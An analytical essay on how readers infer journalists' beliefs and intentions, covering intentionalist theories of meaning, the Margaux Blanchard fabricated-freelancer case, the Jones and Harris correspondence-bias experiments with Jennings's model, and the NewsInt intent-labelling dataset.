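Hypothetical intentionalists, such as the philosopher Jerrold Levinson, hold that a work means whatever a well-informed reader would most reasonably take its writer to have meant. If private papers later show that the writer meant something else, the work's meaning stays the same. Levinson makes an exception for the kind of work it is, such as satire or sincere polemic, which he thinks depends on what the writer actually intended.

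In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), Wayne Booth, another American critic, called readers' picture of the writer the "implied author", which is now the usual term. Readers attribute everything in the text to this figure, including sentences that the real writer wrote without thinking. Booth later added the "career-author", a composite of the implied authors in all of one writer's published work. Someone who has read forty stories by Reyes knows her career-author well, but some of that figure's opinions may come from her city editor.

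A byline can also affect how readers picture the author. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they thought a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. In the paper's own experiment, 556 people read pairs of passages, one by the French novelist Raymond Queneau and one by the language model GPT-4, and chose which better matched a given style. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels. This shows that people judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them, but since the task was about literary style, it doesn't show how far a byline changes the beliefs that readers attribute to a journalist.

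### What a text means and what its writer thought

Suppose we found a diary in which Reyes wrote that she mentioned the council chamber because she thought $2.1 million was a bargain and wanted the council to get some credit. Hirsch would have to say that the story praises the council, though very badly. Carroll could say that her intention failed because the words can't have that meaning. For Levinson, the story still criticises the council, because any informed reader would think so. Wimsatt and Beardsley would not use the diary to interpret the story.

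These writers are all explaining what the story means, and a theory of meaning can't answer the separate question of what Reyes thought. They can all accept that she admired the refurbishment, and the diary is good evidence that she did.

Several of the arguments are therefore irrelevant here. A historian who wants to know what Reyes believed isn't judging her prose, so it doesn't matter whether intention is a desirable standard for judging prose. Levinson's rule doesn't transfer either, because a reasonable hypothesis about Reyes's beliefs is false if she didn't hold them, however many informed readers share it. His rule is much better suited to perceived intent, which researchers can study without finding out what the writer thought.

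Wimsatt and Beardsley's dilemma applies to news too, and they understate how serious it is for readers. Readers can learn a writer's intention from an article only if the writer succeeded in conveying it, and they can't tell whether that happened from the article alone, because a failed compliment like Reyes's can have exactly the same words as a successful insult.

They also say that we should attribute a poem's attitudes to its speaker, and to the poet only by "biographical inference". News reports also have a speaker, with a level and rather impersonal voice that reporters learn in their first job. Henning may sound calm about liver damage because health reporters are expected to write that way.

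Even asking the writer may not help. Wimsatt and Beardsley quote Socrates, who asked poets what their best passages meant and found that almost any bystander could have explained them better. Reporters probably know more about their own beliefs than about their technique. But a reporter who put a sentence last out of habit may still come up with a reason when asked.

Barthes's claim about mixed voices applies more literally to news articles than to Balzac's fiction, since an editor, a source and a reporter may each have supplied part of a paragraph. But his "impossible to know" is too pessimistic for news, because quotation marks identify some of the voices and an edit history can identify others.

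### What a news report commits its writer to

Both essays against the author allow exceptions for writing like Reyes's. Wimsatt and Beardsley say poems differ from "practical messages", which succeed only if we correctly infer the intention behind them. Barthes says the author's death begins when someone recounts an action "no longer in order to act directly upon reality". A report on a library vote tells residents something they may need to act on, so neither essay gives them much reason to ignore the reporter.

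Readers also have a right to expect a reporter to be sincere. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch with a New York Times report by Eileen Shanahan, which said that a group of officials had rejected President Nixon's idea for reducing property taxes. Shanahan was making an assertion, which on Searle's account has four rules:

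- she commits herself to its truth;
- she must be able to give evidence or reasons for it;
- it must not be obviously true to both her and her readers;
- she commits herself to believing it.

If the journalist didn't believe what she reported, she was lying. The novelist Iris Murdoch isn't lying when she describes a lieutenant who never existed, because she is only pretending to make assertions and doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

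The sincerity rule covers only what a reporter asserts. Shanahan committed herself to believing that the officials had rejected Nixon's idea, but not to any view about whether they were right. Reyes likewise committed herself to the 5–4 vote, the savings and the fact that Ames called the closure a tax on children, but not to agreeing with Ames. A reporter can also make this commitment without holding the belief, as liars do. Reporters who write under their own names can lose their jobs for lying, which is a good reason to think that Reyes believed the facts she reported, but a much weaker reason to think that she believed what readers took those facts to suggest.

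The philosopher Paul Grice explained how a writer can convey more than she asserts. In a 1957 article he proposed that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce a belief or other effect in an audience by getting them to recognise that intention. Suppose I show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would alarm him even if he had found it on the pavement. If I draw him a picture of the same scene, it will alarm him only if he realises that I am trying to tell him something.

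Reyes's last sentence works in both ways. The $2.1 million is like the photograph, because it could anger a resident who came across it in the council's accounts. Its position, straight after the two members who didn't call back, is more like the drawing. It suggests selfishness only to readers who assume she put it there for a reason. Grice later called suggestions of this kind implicatures. Readers expect a writer to be relevant, so they look for a meaning that would make the sentence relevant. Implicatures are easy to cancel, and Reyes could have cancelled this one by adding that the money came from a state grant for historic buildings, which the council couldn't have spent on a library.

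Grice's 1957 article also has an example of influence without communication. Someone leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. He hasn't told the detective anything, because he doesn't want the detective to recognise his intention. Slanted reporting can work the same way. If Reyes hoped that the figure would turn readers against the council without their noticing her part in it, she had a hidden intention of this kind. So the claim that she "meant readers to accept" something may refer to an open intention or a hidden one. Readers should be better at detecting open intentions, because a writer who wants her intention recognised will try to make it clear.

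### The Margaux Blanchard articles

In May 2025 WIRED published a feature under the byline Margaux Blanchard about couples who hold their weddings in Minecraft and other online spaces. Business Insider had published two personal essays under the same name in April, one about having a first child at 45 and the other about remote work, which she called the best thing for her as a parent but the worst as a person. In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, an investigation for the British trade publication Press Gazette, Tobitt (2025) found her work at at least six outlets but no record of a journalist by that name. Many of the people she quoted were also untraceable, including a Chicago wedding officiant who supposedly specialised in online ceremonies. Six outlets eventually removed the articles.

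Until then, readers had plenty of material for constructing an implied author. They could picture an older mother who was financially secure, had mixed feelings about working from home and liked odd parts of the internet. Index on Censorship, a free-expression magazine, also described her as a freelance journalist covering human rights, though none of the other articles Tobitt catalogued were on that subject.

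The prose of a WIRED feature was poor evidence of whether a person had written it. Tobitt reported in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that, by WIRED's own account, its editors became suspicious when the writer couldn't supply the details its payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor ran the feature through two AI-detection tools, and both classified it as likely human work. WIRED decided that it was an AI fabrication only after looking more closely at the details and exchanging more messages with the writer. The magazine admitted that the story had not been properly fact-checked.

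Another editor, Jacob Furedi of Dispatch, caught Blanchard by asking questions. She had offered him a piece about Gravemont, which she described as a former mining town in Colorado where people trained for death investigations. No such town exists, and when Furedi couldn't find it online, she replied that she had pieced the story together from public records requests and conversations with former trainees and a former miner. He asked to see the records requests, but she ignored the question in her next email.

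Press Gazette described the articles as apparent "works of fiction", but they weren't fiction in Searle's sense, because whoever submitted them presented inventions as reporting. Searle also holds that wording can't identify a text as fiction, because that depends on what the author intended to do with it. For example, a real reporter could have filed the WIRED feature word for word after interviewing real couples.

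Readers can still attribute an expressed position to the articles. One, for the youth-oriented site Naked Politics, had a headline saying that mental health services were failing, and it criticises those services whoever or whatever produced it. Rabanos and Spaić (2026) defend a similar view about law in *The Death of the Legal Author*. They discuss a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, who revealed in 2023 that ChatGPT had written an act the city council had adopted. They argue that ChatGPT has no intentions, but that people can interpret its text and derive legal norms from it.

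The comparison also suggests that the publishers were responsible for what the articles asserted. Just as the council made the text law by adopting it, WIRED put its authority behind the wedding feature by publishing it. The magazine's editors presumably believed that the couples were real. They later wrote that the pitch had "all the hallmarks of a great Wired story", which shows what they wanted.

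The pitches may be better evidence of what editors wanted than of what Blanchard thought. One magazine editor told Tobitt that Blanchard kept repeating phrases from the editor's own emails. When the editor turned her down and invented an example of what the magazine had been looking for, Blanchard replied that she would interview that example. Nicholas Hune-Brown of The Local, a Toronto magazine, had a similar experience with another freelancer who answered his call for stories about private health care. Roblog's *Investigating a possible scammer in journalism’s AI Era* (2025) quotes his suspicion that he had liked the pitch because a language model was "remixing my own prompt".

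Somebody presumably set up the Blanchard email account, and money is the most likely motive. Blanchard asked Furedi for £500 and received £75 from Naked Politics. Dennett's intentional stance would allow us to treat the account as an agent that wanted commissions, and doing so predicts its emails much better than treating it as a reporter who had investigated Gravemont.

*AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard* (Tobitt, 2025) reports a rival but not very credible explanation from a hoaxer using the name Andrew Frelon, who claimed responsibility. He said he had built an AI system that found or invented trends and sent out pitches "mostly without intervention", to learn whether major outlets would buy the results. But he tagged the post "satire" and "fiction", and he had earlier posed as the spokesman for an AI-generated band. The requests for payment don't count against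 his story, because someone testing whether articles would sell would also ask for money. If he was telling the truth, perhaps nobody read the email about the miner before it went out. In that case, the email would still have been part of a deception, but nobody would have specifically intended to lie to Furedi about a miner.

Finding the person can resolve some of this uncertainty. Steve Dinneen, the editor of City AM Magazine in London, received a pitch about the city's "fried chicken wars" from Joseph Wales, supposedly a writer in the United States. Dinneen traced him to Nairobi and interviewed him by video. The writer, whose real name was Wilson Kaharua, had been generating pitches with the chatbot DeepSeek. He had earned his living from copywriting agencies until AI improved in 2023 and he had to change his approach. "I'm not a scammer," he told Dinneen, "I'm just doing what I have to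 to survive." He had an obvious reason to describe himself that way, and he admitted to using a fake driving licence to get paid. But his need for income is a believable motive, and nobody could have inferred it from the pitch.

Reading more work under the same byline can expose an invented author without outside evidence. After the Blanchard affair, Business Insider deleted at least 34 more personal essays over doubts about who had written them or whether they were true. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* found that one contributor, "Tim Stevensen", had two daughters and a son in one essay and "sons" four months later. A reader of only one of the essays would have had no reason to doubt him. The contradiction is good evidence that somebody made up at least some of the details, but it doesn't identify the writer or show how many people used the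 name.

A long, consistent record wouldn't prove that the author was real either. PPC Land's *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* describes an earlier Press Gazette investigation into four finance journalists who had published more than 1,000 articles between them. Three months later, none had come forward to prove that they existed. A reader could use that many articles to describe each career-author's views on cryptocurrency in detail, but there might still be no person who held those views.

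## The Castro essays: judging writers who were told what to argue

A journalist who wrote every word of her article may still have argued what somebody else wanted, which makes the article weaker evidence of her own view. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people allow for this. They usually show people an essay, tell them that the writer had no choice of side, and ask what the writer really thought.

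People do allow for a writer having been told what to argue, but apparently not enough. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to take what people say as their own view even when circumstances required them to say it. They still disagree about to what extent this is a mistake.

### Three experiments

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, started from a theory in which people reason fairly sensibly. An unpopular opinion is good evidence of what someone thinks if they offer it freely, but poor evidence if they were told to express it. Being told to express a popular opinion should hardly matter, because readers would expect the writer to hold it anyway.

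Few American students in the 1960s supported Fidel Castro. In Experiment I, 51 students at Duke University each read an essay of about 200 words that they believed was another student's answer in a political science exam. The question had told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, told him to criticise it, or let him choose. The essays contained a few spelling mistakes and crossings-out, and Jones and Harris judged them to be about C+ quality. Readers then answered ten questions about Cuba as they thought the writer would, for a total score between 10 (most hostile to Castro) and 70 (most favourable). Experiment II used the same scale.

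| Mean estimate of the writer's attitude | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Experiment I, instructor assigned it | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |
| Experiment II, writer chose the side | 57.67 | 22.89 | 34.78 |
| Experiment II, adviser assigned it | 41.33 | 23.74 | 17.59 |

Readers' estimates of the writer's attitude differed by 21 points between the two assigned essays, half the gap when the writer had chosen which side to argue. Readers therefore still treated an assigned essay as some evidence of the writer's beliefs. The gap is more informative than the scores themselves because the scale had no true neutral point. Its pro-Castro statements were milder than its anti-Castro ones, so a score of 44 doesn't necessarily mean that readers took the writer for a supporter.

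Readers disagreed far more about the assigned defence of Castro than about any other essay. Their estimates of the writer's attitude had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with about 4 for the assigned criticism. Some readers seem to have taken the essay as evidence of the writer's attitude, while others discounted it because the writer had been told what to argue.

Jones and Harris worried that some readers had missed the instruction or hadn't believed in the exam. In Experiment II they told 97 new students that the essay was a draft speech for a college debate, where people often argue for positions they don't hold. Readers of the assigned defence rated the debater's freedom of choice at only 2.08, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had understood that the position was assigned. Even so, readers' estimates of the debaters' own views differed by about 18 points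 between the two assigned speeches. Some readers first had to write an assigned speech themselves, which might have reminded them how little such a speech reveals, but this made no systematic difference to their estimates.

Other groups in Experiment II read a speech that balanced arguments for and against Castro. Readers put the debater's attitude at about 40 when the adviser had told him to criticise Castro, but at 33 when the adviser had told him to defend Castro. A half-hearted speech therefore suggested that the debater opposed his assigned side. The effect was modest, and only seven people read the half-hearted defence. Their rating of 33 was also close to the student readers' own average of 31.67. Readers rated the debater who hedged when told to criticise Castro as no more favourable to Castro than one who had dutifully defended him. Jones and Harris took this as further evidence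 that readers gave the instructions too little weight.

Experiment III replaced Castro with racial segregation, and the essay with a tape-recorded speech by a supposed student from Georgia or New Jersey. The experimenter could be heard giving the speaker a list of ready-made arguments, so that listeners wouldn't assume he had thought of them himself. On a scale from 15 (most in favour of segregation) to 105 (most against), the 121 listeners rated the Northerner 59.73 after an assigned speech for segregation and 89.50 after an assigned speech against it. They rated the Southerner 47.87 and 73.15. For both speakers, the gap between the two ratings was again roughly half as large as when the speaker had chosen his side.

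The original prediction was that choice would matter mainly for surprising opinions. In Experiment I, the difference was in the predicted direction but not significant. The prediction held in Experiment II and for the Northerner, but failed for the Southerner. Jones and Harris suggested afterwards that listeners hadn't assumed that a student from Georgia would favour segregation.

The third experiment is also relevant to claims about a writer's lasting outlook, because a third of its questions concerned matters that the speech never mentioned, such as unions and states' rights. Listeners' estimates of the speaker's views on these matters correlated at 0.85 with their estimates on the speech's own arguments. They inferred a general political outlook from a speech of about 375 words, and did so to some extent even when the speaker had no choice of side.

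### Are readers wrong?

Later researchers have found the same pattern with other topics and in other countries. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated well-known experiments at many sites, gave 7,197 people an essay on the death penalty whose writer had been told which side to argue. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour), readers put the writer's attitude at 10.98 after an essay in favour and 4.45 after one against. They also expected the writers to say much the same if they could talk freely. The original study had found a much larger gap among American students (10.82 and 3.30) than among Japanese students (9.27 and 7.02).

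Replications disagree about how much the assignment matters. Nalipay (2017), in *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes*, gave 145 Filipino students essays about a new reproductive health law. The attitudes they attributed to writers on the two sides differed by about 21 points on a 10–70 scale, whether or not the writers had chosen their side. By contrast, Gill and Andreychik (2014), in *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire*, found a large effect of choice using an affirmative action essay supposedly written for a journalism class. The gap between the two sides was 2.0 standard deviations when the student had chosen the side and 0.84 when the professor had. People who tended to explain others' characters by their life experiences came closest to ignoring the assigned essay.

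These studies show that readers draw the inference, but not that it is false. The writer in the Castro experiments was fictional, like the cartoon student looking for lunch, so he had no real attitude to check the readers' inferences against.

Testing whether readers judge writers' attitudes accurately requires real writers who report their own views. Reeder, Fletcher and Furman ran such a test in 1989. *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions* (Jennings, 2010) reports that the attitudes readers attributed to people who wrote under instruction were closer to the essays than to the views the writers reported. This is much better evidence of a mistake than the Castro experiments provide, although the writers' own reports may be imperfect too.

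*The Perceived Value of Constrained Behavior* reports an experiment in which most participants said that an assigned essay was not useful for judging its writer's attitude, but then judged the writer's attitude to be in line with the essay.

The experiment itself may encourage this. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations of Correspondence Bias in the Jones and Harris Paradigm* describes the psychologist Arthur Miller's argument that participants assume researchers wouldn't ask them to judge an essay that revealed nothing. Jones and Harris had also told participants that the study was about whether people can make valid judgments from very limited information, which encourages them to make one. Another explanation is anchoring, in which readers start from the essay's position and adjust too little for the circumstances. Anchoring could also affect newspaper readers, but Miller's explanation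 wouldn't apply to them because no researcher asks them to judge the reporter.

### When the inference is reasonable

Jones and Harris concluded that readers find assigned essays more informative than "a rational analysis of act and context would suggest". Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, reply that this analysis treats an instruction as if it guaranteed obedience. We learn nothing about a light bulb when it stays dark during a power cut, because no bulb could light. But students can disobey an instructor. In a 1980 study they cite, fewer than 70% of students complied when told to write in support of a controversial school policy.

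A hypothetical example that fits this rate shows why it matters. Suppose 20 of 100 students support the policy and all of them write the essay, while 48 of the 80 opponents comply. Supporters then wrote 20 of the 68 essays, or 29%. A reader of one of these essays should raise the probability that its writer supports the policy from 20% to 29%, even though every student received the same instruction.

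Walker and colleagues also describe a 1995 repetition of the Castro experiment by Morris and Larrick, who asked readers how likely an opponent of Castro would be to write the essay if instructed to. The readers thought an opponent might refuse, and their conclusions about the writer were consistent with their answers.

Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, asked 221 students how common different views of seatbelts were, then had them read an essay on the subject. This separated what they already assumed from what they learned from the essay. Among those who read an assigned essay in favour, the average estimate that the writer favoured seatbelts rose from 60% to 66.5%, which was not a significant change. They were mostly assuming that the writer thought what most people think. An assigned essay against seatbelts changed estimates much more, raising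 the average estimate that the writer opposed them from 26% to 54%. Bayes' rule would give that increase if opponents were about 3.3 times as likely as everyone else to write the essay, which seems high for an essay written to order.

### Jennings's model

Jennings turns the argument into a model that gives an estimate of the writer's attitude rather than a yes or no. It has four quantities:

- a is the writer's attitude, with positive numbers for one side and negative numbers for the other;
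- e is the position that the essay expresses;
- p is the position that the writer was supposed to take;
- s is the pressure to comply, from 0 (none) to 1 (irresistible).

The model assumes that writers compromise between their own view and the assignment. The essay's position is normally distributed around

a(1 − s) + ps

For example, if a writer has a strongly negative attitude (a = −2) and an instructor applies moderate pressure (s = 0.5) to write a strongly positive essay (p = 2), the writer will on average produce a neutral one. The reader sees only the essay and must infer the attitude from it, much as in inverse planning.

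Suppose the reader initially expects attitudes to be normally distributed around 0, and that both this distribution and the essay's have a variance of 1. The best estimate of the attitude is then

(1 − s)(e − ps) / (1 + (1 − s)²)

The term e − ps is the part of the essay's position that the pressure doesn't account for. The rest of the formula determines how far that part should move the reader's estimate.

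| Essay's position (e) | Assigned position (p) | Pressure (s) | Estimated attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Even with no pressure, the estimate is 1.0 rather than 2, because the reader initially expected a moderate writer and the essay may overstate the writer's view. With s at 0.5, the pressure accounts for half of the essay's position and the rest is weaker evidence, so the estimate drops to 0.4. It reaches zero only when the pressure is irresistible. The last row shows the half-hearted essay, which takes a neutral position. A neutral writer under that pressure would have written something more positive, so this writer's own view is probably negative.

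This last result may reconcile two studies that seemed to conflict. In 1971 Jones and other colleagues found that readers of weak assigned essays attributed the opposite view to the writer, but Miller did not find this in 1974. Jennings shows that the same reasoning could produce both results if Miller's weak essays were not as weak as those in the 1971 study, as Miller suspected.

The model can also approximately reproduce the estimates in Experiment I. Jennings assumed that few people supported Castro, then set s at 0 for the chosen essays and 0.6 for the assigned ones. But Jennings picked 0.6 because it fitted the estimates, so the match shows only that consistent reasoning could have produced them. New data from 246 people who read essays on the death penalty gave the model some support. For example, readers who thought the writer had faced more pressure drew weaker conclusions, as predicted,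 but the correlation was only −0.16.

Readers may therefore reason correctly from a mistaken assumption. If they think s is 0.5 when it is really 0.8, they will estimate an attitude of 0.4 when the right estimate is 0.08. This would explain how readers' estimates could be inaccurate in the work of Reeder and colleagues but consistent in that of Morris and Larrick. It would also mean that telling readers to think harder won't help much unless they learn how strong the pressure was.

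### A robot with an assigned opinion

The model is based on the assumption that a speaker has an attitude which could differ from the assigned one. That is doubtful for a robot, which Edwards and Edwards (2022) tested as a speaker in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* They showed 231 American adults who supported legal medical marijuana a one-minute speech for or against it. The speaker was either a research assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and viewers learned that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it.

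Viewers rated the human's attitude at 5.31 after an assigned speech in favour of legalisation and 4.00 after one against, on a scale from 1 (opposes) to 7 (supports). They rated the robot's attitude at 5.63 and 2.48 respectively, a gap more than twice as large. They were also more confident about the robot's attitude than about the human's.

Edwards and Edwards hesitate to call this an error, because a programmed machine presumably has no private opinion that contradicts its speech. Viewers may have treated the robot's programming as its attitude. If so, its instructions would be a reason to take its words at face value, even though instructions are a reason to discount a person's words. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and viewers may instead have thought less about the robot's circumstances.

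### A reporter with an assigned angle

Suppose Reyes's editor asked for a story strongly critical of the library closure, and she wrote one. Positive numbers mean opposition to the closure, and e and p are both 2. If the editor merely suggested the angle and s is 0.5, we should estimate her attitude at 0.4. If the editor would have rejected anything softer and s is 0.8, the estimate is 0.08, and we learn almost nothing about her view from the story.

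Newspaper readers usually can't make this adjustment because nobody tells them about the instruction, so they treat s as 0 and arrive at 1.0. If Reyes had resisted and written an even-handed story, they would have thought she was neutral, but someone who knew about the instruction could infer that she probably favoured the closure. The students in the Castro experiments knew what the writer had been told to argue, and their mistake, if they made one, was to give that knowledge too little weight.

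Editors also don't assign stories at random. Jennings notes that an assigned essay is worthless as evidence only if the assignment had nothing to do with the writer's attitude and the pressure was equally compelling whatever the writer thought. An editor who wants a critical story may well give it to a critical reporter. If such reporters have an average attitude of 1 instead of 0, the estimate for Reyes with s at 0.8 becomes 1.04. Nearly all of that comes from her getting the assignment rather than from what she wrote.

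Fleming and Darley (1989), in *Perceiving Choice and Constraint*, found that people think a writer holds the assigned view when the assignment seems to result from the writer's own purposeful action. Reporters can influence their assignments by asking for a beat or applying to a campaigning paper. Inferring that a reporter shares the paper's view is sensible if the reporter had other offers, but less so if the campaigning paper was the only one hiring.

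The pressure is probably different in a newsroom. A student who refuses to defend Castro may lose some marks, while a reporter who keeps refusing angles may lose her job. But reporters in many countries say they have considerable freedom over emphasis, and an experienced reporter can often talk an editor out of an angle. So s could be higher or lower than in the experiments, and it may differ between two stories by the same reporter in the same week.

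A persuasive article makes the problem worse. Klein and colleagues found a larger gap among readers who thought the essay more persuasive, and Jones and Harris suspected that a well-made argument leads readers to think the writer partly believes it. That might be a fair guess about a student, since most students argue best for what they have already thought about. But reporters routinely write convincing stories from other people's material, so a persuasive story may show only that Reyes is a skilled reporter.

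The model also needs two changes before it fits a news report. First, it should allow for more than one writer. It assumes a single writer who combines a private view with an instruction, but if the editor added the sentence about the council chamber, part of e belongs to the editor. Second, it should let the facts influence e. Someone defending Castro could choose from a wide range of arguments, whereas Reyes had to report a 5–4 vote and a saving of $410,000 whatever she thought of them.

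In one respect, a reporter's views may be easier to infer than a student's. Jennings keeps the random variation in essays constant for simplicity, but professionals probably write more consistently, so a reporter's departure from her instructions is less likely to be an accident. If we cut the variance of e from 1 to 0.25 and keep s at 0.5, the estimate for the strongly critical story rises from 0.4 to 1.0, and the estimate for the even-handed one falls from −0.4 to −1.0.

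Outside evidence could supply some of the missing quantities. The editor's message would show what p was, and Reyes's first draft would show what e was before anyone changed it. Estimating s would be harder, but it would help to know what happened to the last reporter who ignored that editor.

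## NewsInt: labelling the belief, desire and plan behind 12,959 articles

Readers of the Castro essays knew that somebody had told the writers what to argue. Software that analyses news in bulk usually has no such information, and it is trained to reproduce the judgments of readers or of other software. *Understanding News Creation Intents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces NewsInt, a dataset for training such software. It contains 12,959 English-language articles, each with labels for what its creator believed, wanted and planned. The articles came from links posted on the discussion site Reddit, more than half of them in its main politics forum, so they are the sort of news that people like to argue about and don't represent an average day's output.

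An earlier project had asked annotators what they thought an author intended. Wang and colleagues objected that its concept of intent was vague and that it relied on the annotators' intuitions. They wanted to use a definition and a list of questions instead.

### From a state of mind to a label

NewsInt defines intent as a mental state that a person forms through rational planning, based on their desires and beliefs. It takes these components from Davidson, Bratman, Dennett and others. In its example, a writer covering vaccination might believe that vaccines work but have side effects, want to attract readers for profit, and plan to pick out severe cases and quote some doctors. NewsInt also assumes that writers choose the strategies most likely to realise their intents. This is the usual assumption of rationality, and it is what allows anyone to reason from the article back to the writer's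 intent.

Labelling 12,959 articles required turning the definition into a set of choices. This table shows how each part of the definition changed in the process.

| Part | Definition | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A stance, attitude or opinion towards a proposition | Article is for, against or neutral towards its topic |
| Desire | Being disposed to act in ways one thinks will bring something about | One or more of public interest, political interest, economic interest and psychological fulfilment |
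| Plan | A link between actions and their outcomes, formed in response to a desire | Article is fair or unfair |
| Intent as a whole | A mental state formed by planning from beliefs and desires | Harmful or unharmful |

"Public interest" means serving the welfare of the general public, and "political interest" means advancing a particular agenda, such as discrediting a candidate. "Economic interest" means seeking profit, for example from clicks. "Psychological fulfilment" means writing for one's own satisfaction, for example by making up satire for fun or spreading a cause one loves. An intent counts as harmful if it threatens democracy or scientific progress, or would worsen polarisation and hatred.

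The labeller reaches these choices through eight questions, which go roughly as follows for Reyes's report on the Eastgate library:

1. What is the topic, and what is the creator's attitude to it? The closure, and against.
2. Who is the target, and what effect does the author want to have on them? The council, and a negative one.
3. Does the author want to cause debate, trigger any of eight listed emotions or change readers' beliefs? Debate, probably, and anger.
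4. What does the author want overall? Public interest. A labeller who takes Reyes for a campaigner would add political interest.
5. Which of 14 frames does the article use? Economic, and fairness and equality.
6. Which persuasion techniques does it use? Perhaps an attack on the council's reputation.
7. Does it give competing views and enough context? That depends on whether two unreturned phone calls count as seeking the other side.
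8. Is the intent harmful? Most people would probably say no.

A labeller can answer most of these questions only by describing Reyes's story, even though they sound like questions about Reyes herself. The belief label is the clearest case. Wang and colleagues describe it as the attitude of the news towards its topic, which is simply the position the article expresses. The label also depends on how the labeller names the topic, since the same story would be labelled as against if the topic is the closure, but in favour if it is the library. Wang and colleagues labelled three quarters of the articles neutral, but a neutral label is weak evidence that a reporter had no opinion when house rules require neutral copy.

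The plan label also describes the finished article. Reyes may have planned a balanced story but produced an unfair one because two council members wouldn't call her back. In that case, the article would be a poor guide to her plan.

The labeller can't read desire from the text in this way and has to guess. The four options also leave out some obvious motives, such as doing what the editor asked or wanting to finish and go home. "Economic interest" doesn't specify whose interest it means, and a salaried reporter usually earns nothing from an extra click, while the publisher does.

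The overall label mixes what a writer intends with what an article might cause. One article reported that the number of women losing a pregnancy after a COVID-19 vaccine had risen by 366% in six weeks. After working through the questions, a language model concluded that the writer intended to create fear by exaggerating the number of miscarriages, and called the intent harmful. All three people who checked that label accepted it. But "exaggerating" implies that the writer knew the number was overstated. Someone who had misunderstood the figures and was frightened by them might have written the same article to protect people. A health official may reasonably not care whether the writer was deceptive or mistaken, since the article could put women off vaccination either way, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the writer believed.

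Another article argued that supporting tighter gun restrictions is authoritarian, and that stricter control should start with the police. Without the eight questions, the model labelled the piece as harmless and meant to encourage public reflection. With them, it labelled the author's intent as creating controversy and changing public opinion. All three reviewers accepted only the second label. But a sincere opponent of gun control would also want to change public opinion, as would most people who write opinion pieces. The reviewers were agreeing that the article could divide people, which doesn't show whether its author wanted that.

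### Who did the labelling

Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI released in 2022, label the dataset. People checked its labels on 500 randomly chosen articles, and another group labelled a subset of 200 from scratch. Nobody checked the model's labels for the great majority of the articles.

Five postgraduate students in language technology checked the 500 articles, with at least three looking at each. A majority accepted 94% of the belief labels, 97% of the desire labels, 95% of the plan labels and 91% of the labels for overall intent. Reviewers accepted only 71% of the model's intent labels when it answered without the eight questions, so the questions seem to have helped it a good deal.

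But these people saw the model's answer before giving their own. Someone who would never have thought of "economic interest" may still find it reasonable after seeing it. Agreeing that an explanation fits an article is much easier than ruling out the other explanations that fit, so we should expect high acceptance when several sets of beliefs and desires could have produced the same text.

Because of this risk, Wang and colleagues had 200 articles labelled from scratch. They recruited 41 people online, dropped 11 who failed reading and attention tests, and got at least three sets of labels for each article. The model agreed with the majority of these people 74% of the time on whether the intent was harmful. It agreed with people who reviewed its answers for the same articles 78% of the time, and the two groups of people agreed with each other 95% of the time. So the reviewers weren't simply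 accepting the model's labels on these articles. It isn't clear why they accepted so many fewer labels than the 91% accepted among the 500.

Wang and colleagues measured the agreement among the people who labelled the 200 articles with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For the intent labels it was 0.63. If 40% of articles are labelled "harmful", as in the full dataset, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). A kappa of 0.63 then means that two labellers agreed about 82% of the time.

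The people who checked the model's labels on the 500 articles agreed with one another about as often, from 83% of the time for desire to 86% for overall intent. But they only judged whether a label was acceptable, which is easier to agree on than which label to choose.

GPT-3.5 found economic interest in 6,757 of the 12,959 articles, or 52%. The question gave advertising revenue from clicks as an example, and most news sites carry advertisements, so the model may have chosen this option too often. If so, the dataset attributes a profit motive to many writers because of how GPT-3.5 interpreted the option.

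### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues then trained a smaller program, Mint, on 80% of the articles to predict the labels from the text, and tested it on a separate 10%.

| Label | Mint's accuracy | Always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unharmful | 77% | 59% |
| For, against or neutral | 79% | 73% |
| Fair or unfair | 82% | 65% |

Mint clearly learned something, but less about attitude than its 79% accuracy suggests, because a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right for 73% of the test articles. More importantly, accuracy here means matching labels supplied by GPT-3.5, so even a perfect score would show only that a program can reproduce GPT-3.5's labels, not that it is right about the writers.

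The same problem affects a result that Wang and colleagues offer as support for their theory. Articles labelled neutral, or as serving the public interest, were more often labelled fair, and articles labelled as having a slant or serving a special interest were more often labelled unfair. They take this as a sign that writers' plans fit their beliefs and desires. But one model assigned all these labels, answering a series of questions about each article and building on its earlier answers. Its labels would almost certainly be consistent with each other even if the writers' plans did not fit their beliefs and desires.

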